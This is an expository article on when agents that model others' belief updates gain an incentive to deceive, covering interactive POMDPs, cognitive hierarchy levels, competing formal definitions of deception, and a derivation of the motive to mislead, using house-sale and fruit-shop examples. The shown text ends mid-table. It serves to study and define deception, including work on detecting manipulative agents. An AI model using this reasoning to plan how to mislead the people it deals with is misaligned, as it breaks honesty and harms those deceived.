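# Incentives to deceive in agents that model how others update their beliefs

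## How one agent models another's changing beliefs

An agent has an incentive to deceive when it expects to gain by leaving another agent with less accurate beliefs than it could have left. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have all studied when this happens. Much of the recent work starts with an agent that can predict how others will revise their beliefs after watching it, and so can choose its behaviour with those revisions in mind. In this section, the deceiver is the agent that may mislead, and the target is the agent whose beliefs it tries to change.

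House buyers can predict how their behaviour will change a seller's beliefs without using any mathematics. A buyer views a house she badly wants while the seller watches. If she lingers in the kitchen and asks for a second viewing, the seller will conclude that she is keen and hold out for the full price. So she shrugs, mentions another property and leaves early. *A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* (Alon, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) opens with buyers like her and with sellers who ignore the act and stick to their price. Psychologists call the underlying ability theory of mind, which means representing another agent's beliefs and goals and using them to predict its behaviour. To compute this, a machine needs a representation of the seller's beliefs, a rule for how a shrug changes them, and a way to weigh the likely discount against whatever the buyer loses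 by shrugging.

### Beliefs, types and Bayes' rule

In this literature, a belief is a probability distribution over whatever an agent does not know. For example, a seller does not know how much a buyer wants a house. In game theory, an agent's type consists of private characteristics like this one, including preferences and information, which others have to infer.

Suppose the seller initially thinks there is a 40% chance that the buyer is keen and a 60% chance that she is lukewarm. In the seller's experience, 90% of keen buyers ask for a second viewing, compared with 30% of lukewarm ones. To apply Bayes' rule, the seller multiplies the prior probability of each type by the probability that this type would have behaved as observed, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. If the buyer asks, the products are 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for keen and 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 for lukewarm, so the probability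 that she is keen rises to about 67%. If she does not ask, the products are 0.04 and 0.42, and the probability that she is keen drops to about 9%.

A buyer who knows these numbers knows both outcomes before she speaks. The 0.9 and the 0.3, called likelihoods, are the seller's theory of how buyers behave. If keen buyers have learned to keep quiet, the seller will reach the wrong conclusion even with correct arithmetic.

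A player's type can specify beliefs as well as preferences. John Harsanyi introduced types in 1967–68 to model players who are unsure of each other's payoffs. He ran into a regress, because what Ann expects of Bob depends on what Bob expects of Ann, which depends on what Ann expects, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) explains that he avoided the regress by giving each type a belief about the other players' types, so that a single type represents the whole hierarchy of beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, Ann has a belief about Bob's belief about her, because she gives equal probability to two types of Bob, one that is certain she will play "up" and one that gives "up" only a 20% chance.

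### Planning under uncertainty

The standard model of a single agent that plans without seeing everything is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It specifies the possible states, the agent's actions, the probability that each action turns one state into another, the observations the agent might receive and how likely each is, and the rewards. Because the agent never sees the state, it keeps a belief about the state, updates that belief by Bayes' rule after every action and observation, and chooses actions based on it.

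A toy problem called the tiger game shows what beliefs are worth to such an agent. One of two doors hides a prize worth 10 points, and the other hides a tiger that takes away 100. Listening uses up 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. With one move left, opening a door beats listening only if the agent is at least 90% sure where the tiger is. An agent that starts at 50% is 85% sure after one growl, which isn't enough, and 97% sure after two growls from the same side. Listening doesn't change what is behind the doors, so the agent gives up points only to form a belief that helps it choose well.

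A POMDP can model other agents only as a fixed source of noise in the environment, so an agent using one cannot represent that its neighbour also heard a growl and is probably about to open a door.

### The interactive POMDP

*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) fixed this by enlarging the state. In its interactive POMDP (IPOMDP), an agent holds beliefs over interactive states, each of which pairs a physical state of the world with a model of the other agent. For the house buyer, one interactive state might be "sound roof, and a seller who is 40% sure that I am keen". Some models are crude, such as one in which the other agent picks actions at random. More detailed models, which are types in Harsanyi's sense, specify what the other agent believes, wants, can do and can perceive, and assume that it chooses rationally given all that.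 Since its beliefs may include beliefs about models of the first agent, the models nest.

Updating such a belief takes more work than before. Write i for the agent doing the modelling and j for the other, s for the physical state, m for a model of j, a for actions, o for observations, and a prime for "afterwards". Leaving out the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, the update is

b′(s′, m′) ∝ Σ b(s, m) · P(aⱼ | m) · T(s′ | s, aᵢ, aⱼ) · Oᵢ(oᵢ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) · Oⱼ(oⱼ | s′, aᵢ, aⱼ) · τ(m′ | m, aⱼ, oⱼ)

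where the sum runs over every earlier state s and model m, everything j might have done and everything j might have observed. In words: start from what i believed about the world and about j. Weigh each thing j could have done by how likely the model of j makes it (P). Predict how the world responds (T), and check that against what i actually observed (Oᵢ). Then consider what j may have observed (Oⱼ) and work out where that would have moved j's own belief. The last factor, τ, is 1 if Bayes' rule takes j from m to m′ and 0 if it doesn't. Gmytrasiewicz (2020), in *How to Do Things with Words*, picks out two additions to the ordinary POMDP update: the probabilities of the other agent's actions, and the anticipation of what the other agent will observe and conclude.

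The 2005 paper gives an example in which two agents face the same pair of doors. Agent i knows that j begins with no idea where the tiger is and will therefore listen. After listening, j must be either 85% or 15% sure that the tiger is on the left, depending on a growl that i can't hear. Now i itself hears a growl from the left, which makes it 85% sure that the tiger is there. A tiger on the left would probably have growled on the left for j too, so i should be about 75% sure that j also thinks the tiger is probably on the left, even though i hasn't observed j.

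Tracking j in this way improves prediction. In a three-step version of the game, a planner that treats j as noise assumes at every step that j will listen with probability 0.8. The planner that models j's beliefs predicts this with probability 0.966 at the second step, and its plans earn more as a result.

Choosing an action then follows the same pattern as in the single-agent game:

value of an action = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the belief that follows

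Here γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and the agent assumes that it will keep choosing well from its next belief onwards. That belief includes an estimate of what the other agent now thinks, so the calculation takes account of changes in the other agent's beliefs. Suppose a second viewing is worth 2,000 to the buyer because she can have the roof inspected, and that a seller who is 67% sure she is keen will ask 10,000 more than one who is 9% sure. If she means to buy either way, her immediate reward is higher if she goes to the viewing, but the whole sum is higher if she stays away, even though she has no preferences about the seller's beliefs themselves. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow rewards that depend on other agents' models, but they expect that usually only the physical state will matter.

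### Influence through observation only

The buyer cannot directly change the seller's 40% to 10%. This follows from Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's model non-manipulability assumption, under which no action directly alters another agent's model. They say that it rules out "mind control". An agent can instead change the world in a way that the other agent observes, and the other agent then updates its own beliefs. Under a companion assumption, agents cannot directly observe each other's models either, so the buyer has to guess at the seller's 40% and the seller has to guess at her keenness. An agent can still interfere with another's senses, because the modeller can treat whatever affects those senses, such as the lighting in a room, as part of the physical state.

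The assumption that one agent can influence another only through what the other observes is almost obviously true for people, but it can fail for software. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) mentions attackers who have the weights of the target's neural network, and "opponent shaping" algorithms that interfere with how another agent learns. It sets both aside to study manipulation that works through what the target perceives. An IPOMDP likewise describes agents that mislead each other through what they observe, and doesn't cover one agent rewriting another's code.

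### Levels

A computer can finish the calculation only if the nesting of models stops somewhere. The usual solution is to build the models from the bottom up, and an agent's level is how far up it is. The numbering below starts at −1, as in Alon and colleagues' 2023 paper on buyers and sellers.

| Level | What the agent models | In the house sale |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | Nobody | A buyer who asks for a second viewing whenever she would like one |
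| 0 | A level −1 agent | A seller who reads the request as a plain sign of interest |
| 1 | A level 0 agent | A buyer who foresees that reading and plans around it |
| 2 | A level 1 agent | A seller who expects buyers to plan around it |

The sellers at levels 0 and 2 use the same rule but put different likelihoods into it. Suppose that keen buyers at level 1 hold back so often that they ask for a second viewing only three times in ten, the same rate as lukewarm buyers. For the level 2 seller, a request has a likelihood of 0.3 under either type, so the belief stays at 40%. The level 0 seller's belief still rises to 67% after the same request.

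Authors define the levels differently. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi (2005) start at level 0, with an agent that treats others as noise. Alon and colleagues (2023) have each agent model only the level immediately below. They attribute the same strict nesting to Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, whose definitions in fact allow models from every lower level. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games*, Camerer, Ho and Chong (2004) assume that a player who thinks k steps ahead expects the others to be a mixture of players who think fewer steps ahead. They found that strict nesting fits their data about as well, but that it makes a player's beliefs about the others less accurate the more steps the player thinks ahead.

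On either version, no agent can represent another at or above its own level. This is partly a matter of definition, since an agent that held beliefs about level 2 agents would be at level 3. But adding levels doesn't remove the limit. To predict every possible opponent, an agent would have to model opponents who model it in full, which would require a complete model of itself inside itself. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi compare this obstacle to Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the halting problem, where self-reference also rules out any general procedure. They conclude that a finitely nested agent may fail to predict a more sophisticated opponent.

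Adding levels also increases the computation required. With at most M candidate models at each level, solving a level l problem means solving on the order of M to the power l ordinary POMDPs, each of which is hard to solve. With ten candidates per level and three levels, that is about a thousand POMDPs.

### Finite levels and equilibrium

Most of game theory doesn't use the ladder. It looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, each the best reply to the others, with beliefs that follow from those strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Camerer and colleagues split this into two requirements: players respond rationally to their beliefs, and those beliefs match what the others really do. The second requirement is the one that matters for deception, because a seller in equilibrium may be unsure whether a particular buyer is keen but cannot be wrong about how often keen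 buyers shrug, as a level 0 seller facing a level 1 buyer is.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi objected to equilibrium as a guide to action because a game may have several equilibria with no clear way to choose among them, and because an equilibrium strategy doesn't specify what an agent should do when it has reason to think the others aren't playing theirs. In 2020, Gmytrasiewicz added that equilibrium analysis handles infinitely nested beliefs by assuming that beliefs and rationality are common knowledge, a state that some theorists argue real agents never reach.

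People seem to reason only a step or two ahead in some games but play close to equilibrium in others. In the "beauty contest" game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. The only equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0. A player who expects random picks, averaging 50, picks 33, and one who expects 33 picks 22. Camerer and colleagues report that groups playing for the first time average between 20 and 35, which looks much more like a step or two of reasoning than equilibrium, although the average falls close to 0 with repetition. In other games, such as deciding whether to enter a market with limited demand, people play near equilibrium on the first try. An average of about 1.5 steps fits data from many games. Camerer's count starts at 0 with players who choose at random, so on the scale that starts at −1 the average person is between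 levels 0 and 1, around the point where planning through someone else's inference begins. These games were not about deception, so the figure may not apply to it.

Modelling beliefs about beliefs to only a finite depth limits what an agent can represent, and at least one approach avoids this limit. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves game theory's "grain of truth" problem. A Bayesian player learns to predict the others if its prior gives positive probability to what they actually do. The difficulty is finding a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies to beliefs about that set. Earlier impossibility results had suggested that only small sets would work. Wyeth and colleagues use a "reflective oracle", a mathematical device that settles on one consistent answer when agents'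 predictions depend on each other in a circle. Their set includes every computable strategy along with the best replies, so an agent can allow for an opponent as capable as itself. In a known, infinitely repeated game, such players converge to approximate equilibrium.

The strategies are only "limit-computable", which means that a program can get as close to them as one likes but cannot compute how close it has got. Convergence is also a long-run result, so it is of little use to a seller who will meet this buyer only once.

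## What counts as deception, as opposed to lying, concealment and harm

The buyer who shrugs and leaves early has said nothing false, but whether she has deceived the seller depends on the definition of deception. Some definitions are based on what she communicates, others on what the seller ends up believing, and others on who gains or loses. They classify ordinary cases differently, especially false signals that everyone has come to expect.

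### Lies, deceptive messages and damage

*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel 2019, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 2020) gives each of these aspects its own term. In the model, a sender who knows the state of the world sends a message to a receiver, who sees it and then makes a decision. A message can be anything the receiver observes, including a shrug or a bet.

A message whose accepted meaning has the form "the state is one of these" is true if the actual state is among those named and a lie if it is not. It is the whole truth if it names only the actual state. A shrug has no accepted meaning, so it is neither true nor a lie. Whether a message is a lie therefore doesn't depend on what the speaker hopes to achieve. Sobel defends this definition with an experiment by Linda Coleman and Paul Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the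 statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. The four stories that people most often called lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false.

Deception depends on the receiver's beliefs, or more exactly on the sender's model of how the receiver forms them. A message m is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message n that gives the truth some probability, and

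belief after m = p × belief after n + (1 − p) × ρ

where p is at least 0 and less than 1, and ρ is a probability distribution that gives the truth no probability at all. In words, the belief after m is a diluted version of the belief after n, and everything used to dilute it is false.

Suppose a buyer is keen, but the seller thinks she may also be lukewarm or just browsing. If she asks for a second viewing (n), the seller's probabilities for the three types will be 50%, 30% and 20%. If she leaves early (m), they will be 25%, 25% and 50%. The second belief is half of the first (25, 15 and 10 points) plus 10 points on lukewarm and 40 on browsing, both of which are false. Leaving early is therefore deceptive, with p equal to one half. An equivalent test uses odds: m is deceptive if, compared with n, it worsens the odds of the truth against at least one false state and improves them against none.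 Here the odds of keen fall from 5:3 to 1:1 against lukewarm, and from 5:2 to 1:2 against browsing.

An action can lower the probability that the seller gives to the truth without being deceptive. Suppose a low offer would convince the seller that the buyer isn't browsing, but would also suggest that she is lukewarm. The seller would then give 40% to the truth, 60% to her being lukewarm and 0% to her browsing. The truth gets 10 points less than if she had asked for a viewing, but the seller has ruled out browsing. A seller who cares mostly about that is better off, so the low offer doesn't count as deceptive.

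Strong deception reverses the mixture. A message m is strongly deceptive if some n leads to a different belief and

belief after n = p × belief after m + (1 − p) × certainty of the truth

so that n would have moved the receiver from the belief after m straight towards the truth. If the buyer could have done something that produced 40%, 20% and 40%, leaving early would be strongly deceptive, because four fifths of 25, 25 and 50, plus 20 points for keen, gives exactly those numbers. With only two states the two kinds of deception coincide. With three or more, beliefs seldom line up so neatly, and strong deception is rare.

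Both formulas compare m with another message that the sender could have sent, not with what the receiver believed beforehand. In the earlier example, the seller starts out 40% sure that the buyer is keen and becomes 67% sure if she asks for a second viewing. If a keen buyer also has a letter from her bank that would make the seller 95% sure, asking for the viewing without showing the letter is deceptive, even though it makes the seller's belief more accurate than it was. Sobel rejects the prior belief as a baseline because using it can mean blaming senders for things they cannot affect. If the seller became equally more doubtful whatever a keen buyer did, all her options would be deceptive by that standard, but none would be by Sobel's, since a receiver whose beliefs don't respond to the message cannot be deceived.

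A message is damaging if another available message would have led the receiver to a decision that gave them a higher payoff in the actual state. This definition covers only harm done through messages, so a person who keeps money they could have shared has damaged nobody in this sense.

The last two terms concern the sender's payoff. A charade is behaviour that the sender would not choose if the receiver already knew the truth, because another action would then give the sender a higher payoff. A bluff is a charade that is also deceptive. The keen buyer, who values a second viewing at 2,000, has no reason to skip it if the seller already knows that she is keen. Skipping it to look lukewarm is a bluff. It is also damaging if it gets her a lower price, but it is not a lie.

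A charade need not deceive anyone. In a standard model of job markets, able workers pay for an education that teaches them nothing, because employers can tell from it who is able. The employers end up with accurate beliefs, but no worker would pay for the education if employers already knew who was able. Under this definition, cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and matter only through the receiver's response, can't be a charade. If the receiver knew the truth, all such messages would earn the sender the same payoff. A costless false claim that wins a sale may therefore be a lie, deceptive and damaging without being a bluff.

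### Three rival definitions

Most philosophers treat intention as central to deception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition: to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. A common amendment also counts causing someone to keep such a belief. "Deceive" is a success verb, so an attempt that fails to produce a false belief is not deception, whereas a lie that nobody believes is still a lie. Some philosophers also require the deceiver to cause the false belief by means of evidence. On this view, operating on a person's brain until he believes in vampires doesn't deceive him. The IPOMDP framework similarly excludes direct changes to another agent's model.

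This definition is hard to apply to an agent whose beliefs are probabilities, because such an agent may never fully believe anything. Work on IPOMDP agents uses a ranking instead. A policy is deceptive if it maximises the deceiver's reward and if the target, after observing it, rates some false type at least as likely as the true one. The buyer's early exit qualifies because the seller then thinks there is a 50% chance that the buyer is browsing and a 25% chance that she is keen. Withholding the bank's letter doesn't qualify, because the seller still thinks the buyer is probably keen.

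The philosopher Brian Skyrms wanted a definition of deception that would also cover insects and bacteria. His 2010 book *Signals* defines a signal as misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Such a signal is deceptive if senders use it systematically and it leaves them better off, and the receiver worse off, than if the receiver had known the truth.

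Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, accept that a deceptive signal misleads its receiver and benefits its sender, but they reject both of these tests. Their counterexample to the first is a shell game. A ball is under one of three cups. You lift the third, find nothing, and your probabilities go from one third each to one half, one half and zero. One of the two remaining cups is also empty, and its probability has gone up, so by Skyrms's test seeing the empty third cup has misled you, even though you have only learned something true. Under the same test, a change and its reversal can both be misleading. If the ball is under the first cup, going from equal thirds to 40%, 40% and 20% is misleading because the second cup's probability rose, and going back is misleading because the third's did. Fallis and Lewis would instead call a signal misleading when it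 makes the whole distribution less accurate.

They object that the second test compares the sender's payoff with the wrong alternative. In one of their games, a misleading signal earns the sender 4, where a fully informed receiver's response would have earned 0, so the sender "benefits". But another signal, which misleads nobody, would have earned 12, so the misleading one looks like a mistake. In another game, a misleading signal earns the sender 5 and the honest option earns 2. A fully informed receiver's response would have earned 10, but no available signal can fully inform the receiver. Senders will come to use the misleading signal more and more, yet by Skyrms's test they don't benefit from it. Comparing the signal with others the sender could actually send fixes both errors, and Sobel treats beliefs in the same way.

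Other critics have also found the definition too broad. Fallis had already argued, in *Skyrms on the Possibility of Universal Deception* (2015), that signals Skyrms called deceptive merely left the receiver less well informed than she could have been. Martínez, in *Deception as Cooperation*, found that even perfectly cooperative communication can meet the definition.

### Five test cases

The table applies the four definitions to five cases. Several verdicts depend on details that the descriptions leave open.

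| Case | Sobel | Traditional philosophy | IPOMDP agents | Skyrms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales exaggeration that everyone discounts | Lie, no deception | No deception | No deception | No deception |
| Misleading by true statements | Deception, no lie | Deception, no lie | Only if a false type draws level or ahead | Deception if the speaker gains and the listener loses |
| Poker face | Deception if the opponent would have believed a more revealing look | Concealment only | Depends on what the opponent already thought | No deception |
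| Doctor's protective silence | Deception if the patient would have believed the diagnosis | Only if it keeps a false belief alive | Only if the patient thinks a false diagnosis at least as likely | No deception |
| Firefly imitating a mating signal, after the prey has adapted | Depends on its other signals | No deception, for lack of intention | Deception while mates outnumber predators | Deception |

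Suppose that every seller on a website adds one star to the true quality of their goods, and every shopper subtracts one. A seller of four-star goods who claims five stars is lying in Sobel's sense but deceives nobody, because shoppers end up believing the truth. An honest claim of four stars would deceive them, because they would conclude three. The definitions disagree only about whether the seller who claims five is lying. On the traditional account, a liar must intend the listener to believe the statement, and a seller who expects the discount has no such intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several philosophers who drop that requirement, partly to cover a guilty student who denies cheating to a dean who already knows. The definitions agree that the seller deceives nobody only while every shopper subtracts a star. Newcomers who took five stars literally would end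 up with a false belief.

**True statements.** John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him last night. Philosophers call such an answer a palter. Mary doesn't lie, but she deceives John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino. Sobel's definition also counts this as deception, because a plain "yes" would have left him with a more accurate belief. The IPOMDP definition can miss a palter, since it counts a change in belief only when it changes how the target ranks the possibilities. If John was 95% sure that she had seen Valentino and her answer brings him down to 55%, he still ranks the truth first. Nor would the definition count it as deception if a buyer lowered a seller's confidence that she is keen from 95% to 55%, however much money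 she saved. A defender could reply that many targets act on whichever type seems most likely, so only a change in the ranking matters for them. That reply doesn't cover a seller whose asking price rises smoothly with the buyer's apparent keenness.

A poker player who keeps the same blank expression whatever cards she holds gives her opponent no information. Most philosophers would say that she is withholding information, not deceiving him. Under Sobel's definition, the answer depends on the opponent. She cannot deceive him with her face if he ignores faces. But if he would have taken a smile as a sign of a strong hand, keeping a blank face with a strong hand is deceptive, because a smile would have moved him closer to the truth. Many people will find that too broad, and Sobel concedes that the definition may permit "too much" deception. One reply is that whether the behaviour does harm is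 a separate question. Another is that regulators already treat omissions this way. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's policy on deceptive advertising, for example, leaving information out can deceive.

The IPOMDP definition has a different problem here, since it makes a player responsible for a belief she did nothing to create. Suppose the opponent thinks that 70% of hands are weak. By this definition, the player's blank face deceives him when she holds a strong hand but not when she holds a weak one, although it leaves his belief at 70% either way. A defender of the definition could answer that it applies to policies chosen for reward, and that a player who profits from her opponent's wrong guess is exploiting it whether or not she caused it. That may be a good reason for the opponent to be careful, but it doesn't make her the cause of his belief.

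Bluffing with a large bet is a more straightforward case of deception. The bet makes the opponent think a strong hand is more likely when the bluffer's hand is weak, and if the opponent folds, the bluffer gains at their expense. Even an opponent who knows that players bluff has reason to associate big bets with good cards.

A doctor keeps the details of a terminal diagnosis from a patient to spare him distress. Sobel uses this case to show that deception can benefit the person deceived. The deception isn't damaging if the patient would have done no better with the news. Skyrms's definition excludes the case because the patient isn't worse off and the doctor gains nothing. Fallis and Lewis drop the requirement that the receiver lose, so that white lies can count as deception, but they still require the sender to benefit. They can extend "benefit" to include help given to relatives, who share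 the sender's genes. That doesn't cover an unrelated patient, and they concede that their framework may not cover human deception from which the deceiver gains nothing. On the traditional definition, the doctor deceives the patient if he believes he will recover and she stays silent so that he will go on believing it. If he has no opinion, she only keeps him ignorant. The IPOMDP definition allows for a kind motive, since the doctor's reward may include the patient's peace of mind.

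### The firefly after its prey has adapted

Females of the firefly genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flash of another genus, *Photinus*, and eat the males that come. The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a numerical example in which a male approaching a patch of forest assigns probability 1/3 to finding a mate, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. When the imitation is new, a flash makes him certain he has found a mate, so he assigns zero probability to a predator even when a predator produced the flash. Every definition above counts this as deception except the traditional one, which requires an intention that a firefly cannot have.

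If the males adapt, their beliefs come to reflect how often predators flash. A flash then rules out the empty patch and leaves a probability of 2/3 for a mate and 1/3 for a predator, which doubles the probability the male assigns to the truth. Fallis and Lewis (2019) accepted that the signal no longer deceives the adapted male, because he learns something true, as in the shell game. They called the signal sneaky instead of deceptive.

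Readers of the essay objected that the probability of the true state is the wrong thing to track. One gave the example of a person searching for an object that is equally likely to lie in any of four directions. Two thirds of witnesses say where it is, and the hostile third point the opposite way. The object is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". The searcher's probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but her probability for south rises to 2/3, so she walks directly away from the object. Whether her beliefs have become less accurate depends on the measure. They improve under the logarithmic rule, which uses only the probability of the truth. They get worse under the Brier rule, which adds up the squared errors for all four directions, because that sum rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Fallis and Lewis stayed neutral between these rules because their own examples came out the same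 under both, but this example does not. Sobel's definition still counts the message as deceptive, because the witness could have said "north".

The firefly is a harder case for that definition. If the predator could instead give a flash that males associate with predators, the definition counts imitating a mate as deceptive. If its only alternative is to stay dark, which males take to mean an empty patch, imitation leads them to assign a higher probability to the truth, that a predator is there, than darkness would. The definition then doesn't count imitation as deceptive, even though the male is in the same danger.

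Some philosophers have tried to solve the problem by separating what a signal means from the information it carries. Skyrms and Barrett (2019), in *Propositional content in signals*, propose that a signal's meaning comes from the contexts in which sender and receiver want the same thing. "Wolf" therefore keeps its meaning even if the boy who cries wolf accounts for most of its use. Likewise, the firefly flash means "I am a sexually receptive *Photinus*", so it is false when a predator sends it, even if males know how likely it is to come from a predator. Fallis and Lewis (2021), in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, use a new account of what signals mean to argue, contrary to their earlier view, that mimicry does mislead its target.

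Artiga and Paternotte (2023), in *Deception as Mimicry*, look for the falsehood in the receiver instead of the signal. On their account, a trait deceives if its function is to make the receiver represent something false by partly copying something else. The predatory firefly's flash deceives because natural selection favoured it for making males represent a mate. Hiding the truth does not count as deception. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste bad, so a bird that avoids them may not know which it has seen, but neither species' appearance has the function of giving the bird a false idea. The account handles the firefly well, but its implications are less clear for an agent that holds only probabilities, such as an IPOMDP planner. Artiga and Paternotte suggest that a full account might have to include raising the probability of a false representation, which is close to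 the test that failed on the shell game.

The discounted five-star claim and the predator's flash both have false meanings, so false meaning alone cannot explain why only the flash deceives. The difference is in what the target ends up believing. The shopper is right about the goods in front of him. The adapted male is right about how often flashes come from predators, but he still thinks a mate is twice as likely as a predator when he is flying towards a predator. A fully anticipated false signal stops deceiving when the target can work back from it to the truth. Knowing only how often such signals are false protects the target on average, but he can still be wrong about a particular sender.

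### Choosing a definition by the target's decision

Sobel's later work, *On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (2023), suggests why no single measure of distance from the truth has become standard. It matches each definition of deception to a class of preferences. Under a given definition, one belief is more deceptive than another exactly when it is more damaging for targets with preferences in the matching class. The abstract of a further talk, *On the Relationship Between Damage and Deception*, describes the same programme.

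Strong deception corresponds to all possible preferences the target might have. A regulator who knows nothing about the target can be confident that a strongly deceptive message never helps the target and may hurt them, but will find few such messages. The ordinary definition, with its false dilution, corresponds to targets who have one correct action in each state and earn nothing from any other action, such as a shopper choosing which product to buy. Knowing more about the target's preferences narrows the class of preferences to consider, which lets the regulator rank more beliefs by how deceptive they are.

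If the target only has to accept or reject something, the relevant belief is the probability that accepting is right. A message is then deceptive if accepting would be a mistake and another message would have made that probability lower, or if accepting would be right and another message would have made it higher. Sobel's example is Volkswagen, which advertised clean diesel cars while hiding devices that cheated emissions tests. The definition also covers the firefly case, where the male should approach only if there is a mate. A flash puts the probability of a mate at 2/3 and darkness puts it at zero, so the predator's flash is deceptive even if darkness is its only alternative.

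When a buyer is deciding how much to buy, the order of the states matters. When the true quality is the lowest that the buyer considers possible, a message that exaggerates it is deceptive if a milder exaggeration was available. Kellogg's advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. The Federal Trade Commission argued that this was misleading though not literally false, since half of the children in the study showed no improvement. In Sobel's terms, the claim did damage by leading people to buy too much cereal.

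Another definition in the family is close to the ranking that IPOMDP researchers use. A belief is "zenith deceptive" if it ranks some false state as more likely than the true one when another belief would have ranked the true state first. This definition suits a target who bets on the most likely state and earns the same for every correct guess. Unlike the IPOMDP definition, it requires a better alternative belief, so a poker player doesn't count as deceptive because of what her opponent believed before the game.

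Here, an agent deceives a target if it chooses a behaviour while expecting that an available alternative would leave the target with more accurate beliefs. This definition keeps Sobel's baseline and treats harm separately. It requires less than the philosophers' definitions, since the agent must foresee the effect on the target's beliefs but need not intend it. Causal models of games give a precise account of the difference between foreseeing and intending an effect.

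## Why predicting belief changes creates a motive to mislead

The keen house buyer has no preferences about the seller's beliefs, but she misleads the seller because it lowers the price. In *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2026), the journal version of their 2024 paper on manipulation, Alon, Barnby and colleagues derive this motive for an agent that only maximises its own reward.

### Immediate and later effects

The derivation starts by asking how an agent's expected total reward changes when it changes its behaviour a little. There are two parts to the answer:

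change in value = immediate effect + γ × later effect

The immediate effect is the change in the agent's reward now, given what the other agent is already doing. If the house buyer skips the second viewing, she loses the inspection, so the immediate effect is −2,000. The later effect covers everything she can expect afterwards, discounted by γ. Some of it doesn't involve the seller. For example, she might use the free afternoon to see another house. The rest comes through the seller. Her action changes the seller's belief, which changes what the seller does, and that changes the buyer's payoff.

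By the chain rule of calculus, the effects of the three steps multiply. Write π for the deceiver's behaviour now, b for the target's belief, σ for the target's behaviour at the next step and V for the deceiver's value from then on. The part of the later effect that passes through the target is

∂V/∂π = ∂V/∂σ × ∂σ/∂b × ∂b/∂π

In the house sale, staying away lowers the seller's belief that the buyer is keen from 67% to 9%, a drop of 58 percentage points. Each point lowers the price by about 172, so the buyer saves about 10,000 in total, which is more than the missed inspection was worth to them.

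Because the three terms multiply, the whole effect disappears if any of them is zero:

- **Action to belief.** The seller is out while the buyer looks round, or expects keen and lukewarm buyers to behave identically. Nothing she does at the viewing then changes the seller's belief.
- **Belief to choice.** The seller is an executor who has to sell at a price fixed by a court. The buyer can fool the executor completely and still pay the same.
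- **Choice to payoff.** The visitor is a neighbour who came out of curiosity and will never make an offer. The asking price makes no difference to her.

A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but some choices change only in response to large ones. Suppose the seller charges the high price whenever it believes the buyer is more than 50% likely to be keen. Lowering that belief from 67% to 66% doesn't affect the price, so the middle term is zero there, but lowering it to 9% brings the price down. Checking for a motive to mislead therefore requires working out the full change an action would cause.

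If no term is zero, the agent has a reason to influence the target, but not necessarily to mislead. A lukewarm buyer gets a better price if the seller knows she is lukewarm, so she does best by showing it.

The payoffs are the same whether or not the buyer can predict anything. A level −1 buyer, who models nobody, would also save 10,000 by staying away, but she goes to the viewing because she doesn't take the saving into account. In the 2024 version of the paper, Alon and colleagues separate the motivation to deceive from the capacity to do it. An agent without a model of the target can still acquire the capacity by trial and error if it can try many actions on a target that doesn't adapt. An agent that can predict the target's belief update can find the profitable action before its first attempt.

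### A shop with two fruits

The 2023 study by Alon and colleagues models this chain as a three-stage game that is small enough to solve, in which a buyer and a seller meet once.

1. The buyer stands at the entrance to a T-shaped maze with an apple at the end of one arm and an orange at the end of the other. She walks to one fruit and eats it. Her payoff is what the fruit is worth to her minus the distance she walked.
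2. The seller has seen which fruit she took and knows both distances, but doesn't know her tastes. The seller sets a price for each fruit.
3. The buyer has to buy one fruit at the posted price. Her payoff is what it is worth to her minus the price, and the seller earns the price.

The buyer's values for the two fruits add up to 10, as do the two distances and the two prices. A buyer who values apples at 7 therefore values oranges at 3, and lowering the price of apples raises the price of oranges. Before the game, the seller considers every value from 0 to 10 equally likely. Buyers choose with some noise, usually taking the better option but sometimes the other when the two are close.

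Under these rules, if an apple is worth r to the buyer and lies d steps away, taking the apple first beats taking the orange first by 2(r − d). A naive buyer therefore tends to take the apple first when r is greater than d.

### When a costly ruse breaks even

A simplified version of the game shows when a buyer gains by taking the fruit she likes less. She values an apple at 7 and an orange at 3. These values come from *Mind Games*, Dayan's lecture slides on this research, but the prices are invented for illustration. Suppose the seller later charges 6 for an apple after inferring that the buyer likes apples, and 4 otherwise. She buys the apple in the last stage at either price, because the orange would cost more than it is worth to her.

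| Distance to apple and orange | First fruit | Payoff now | Later apple price | Payoff later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | Apple | 2 | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 and 5 | Orange | −2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
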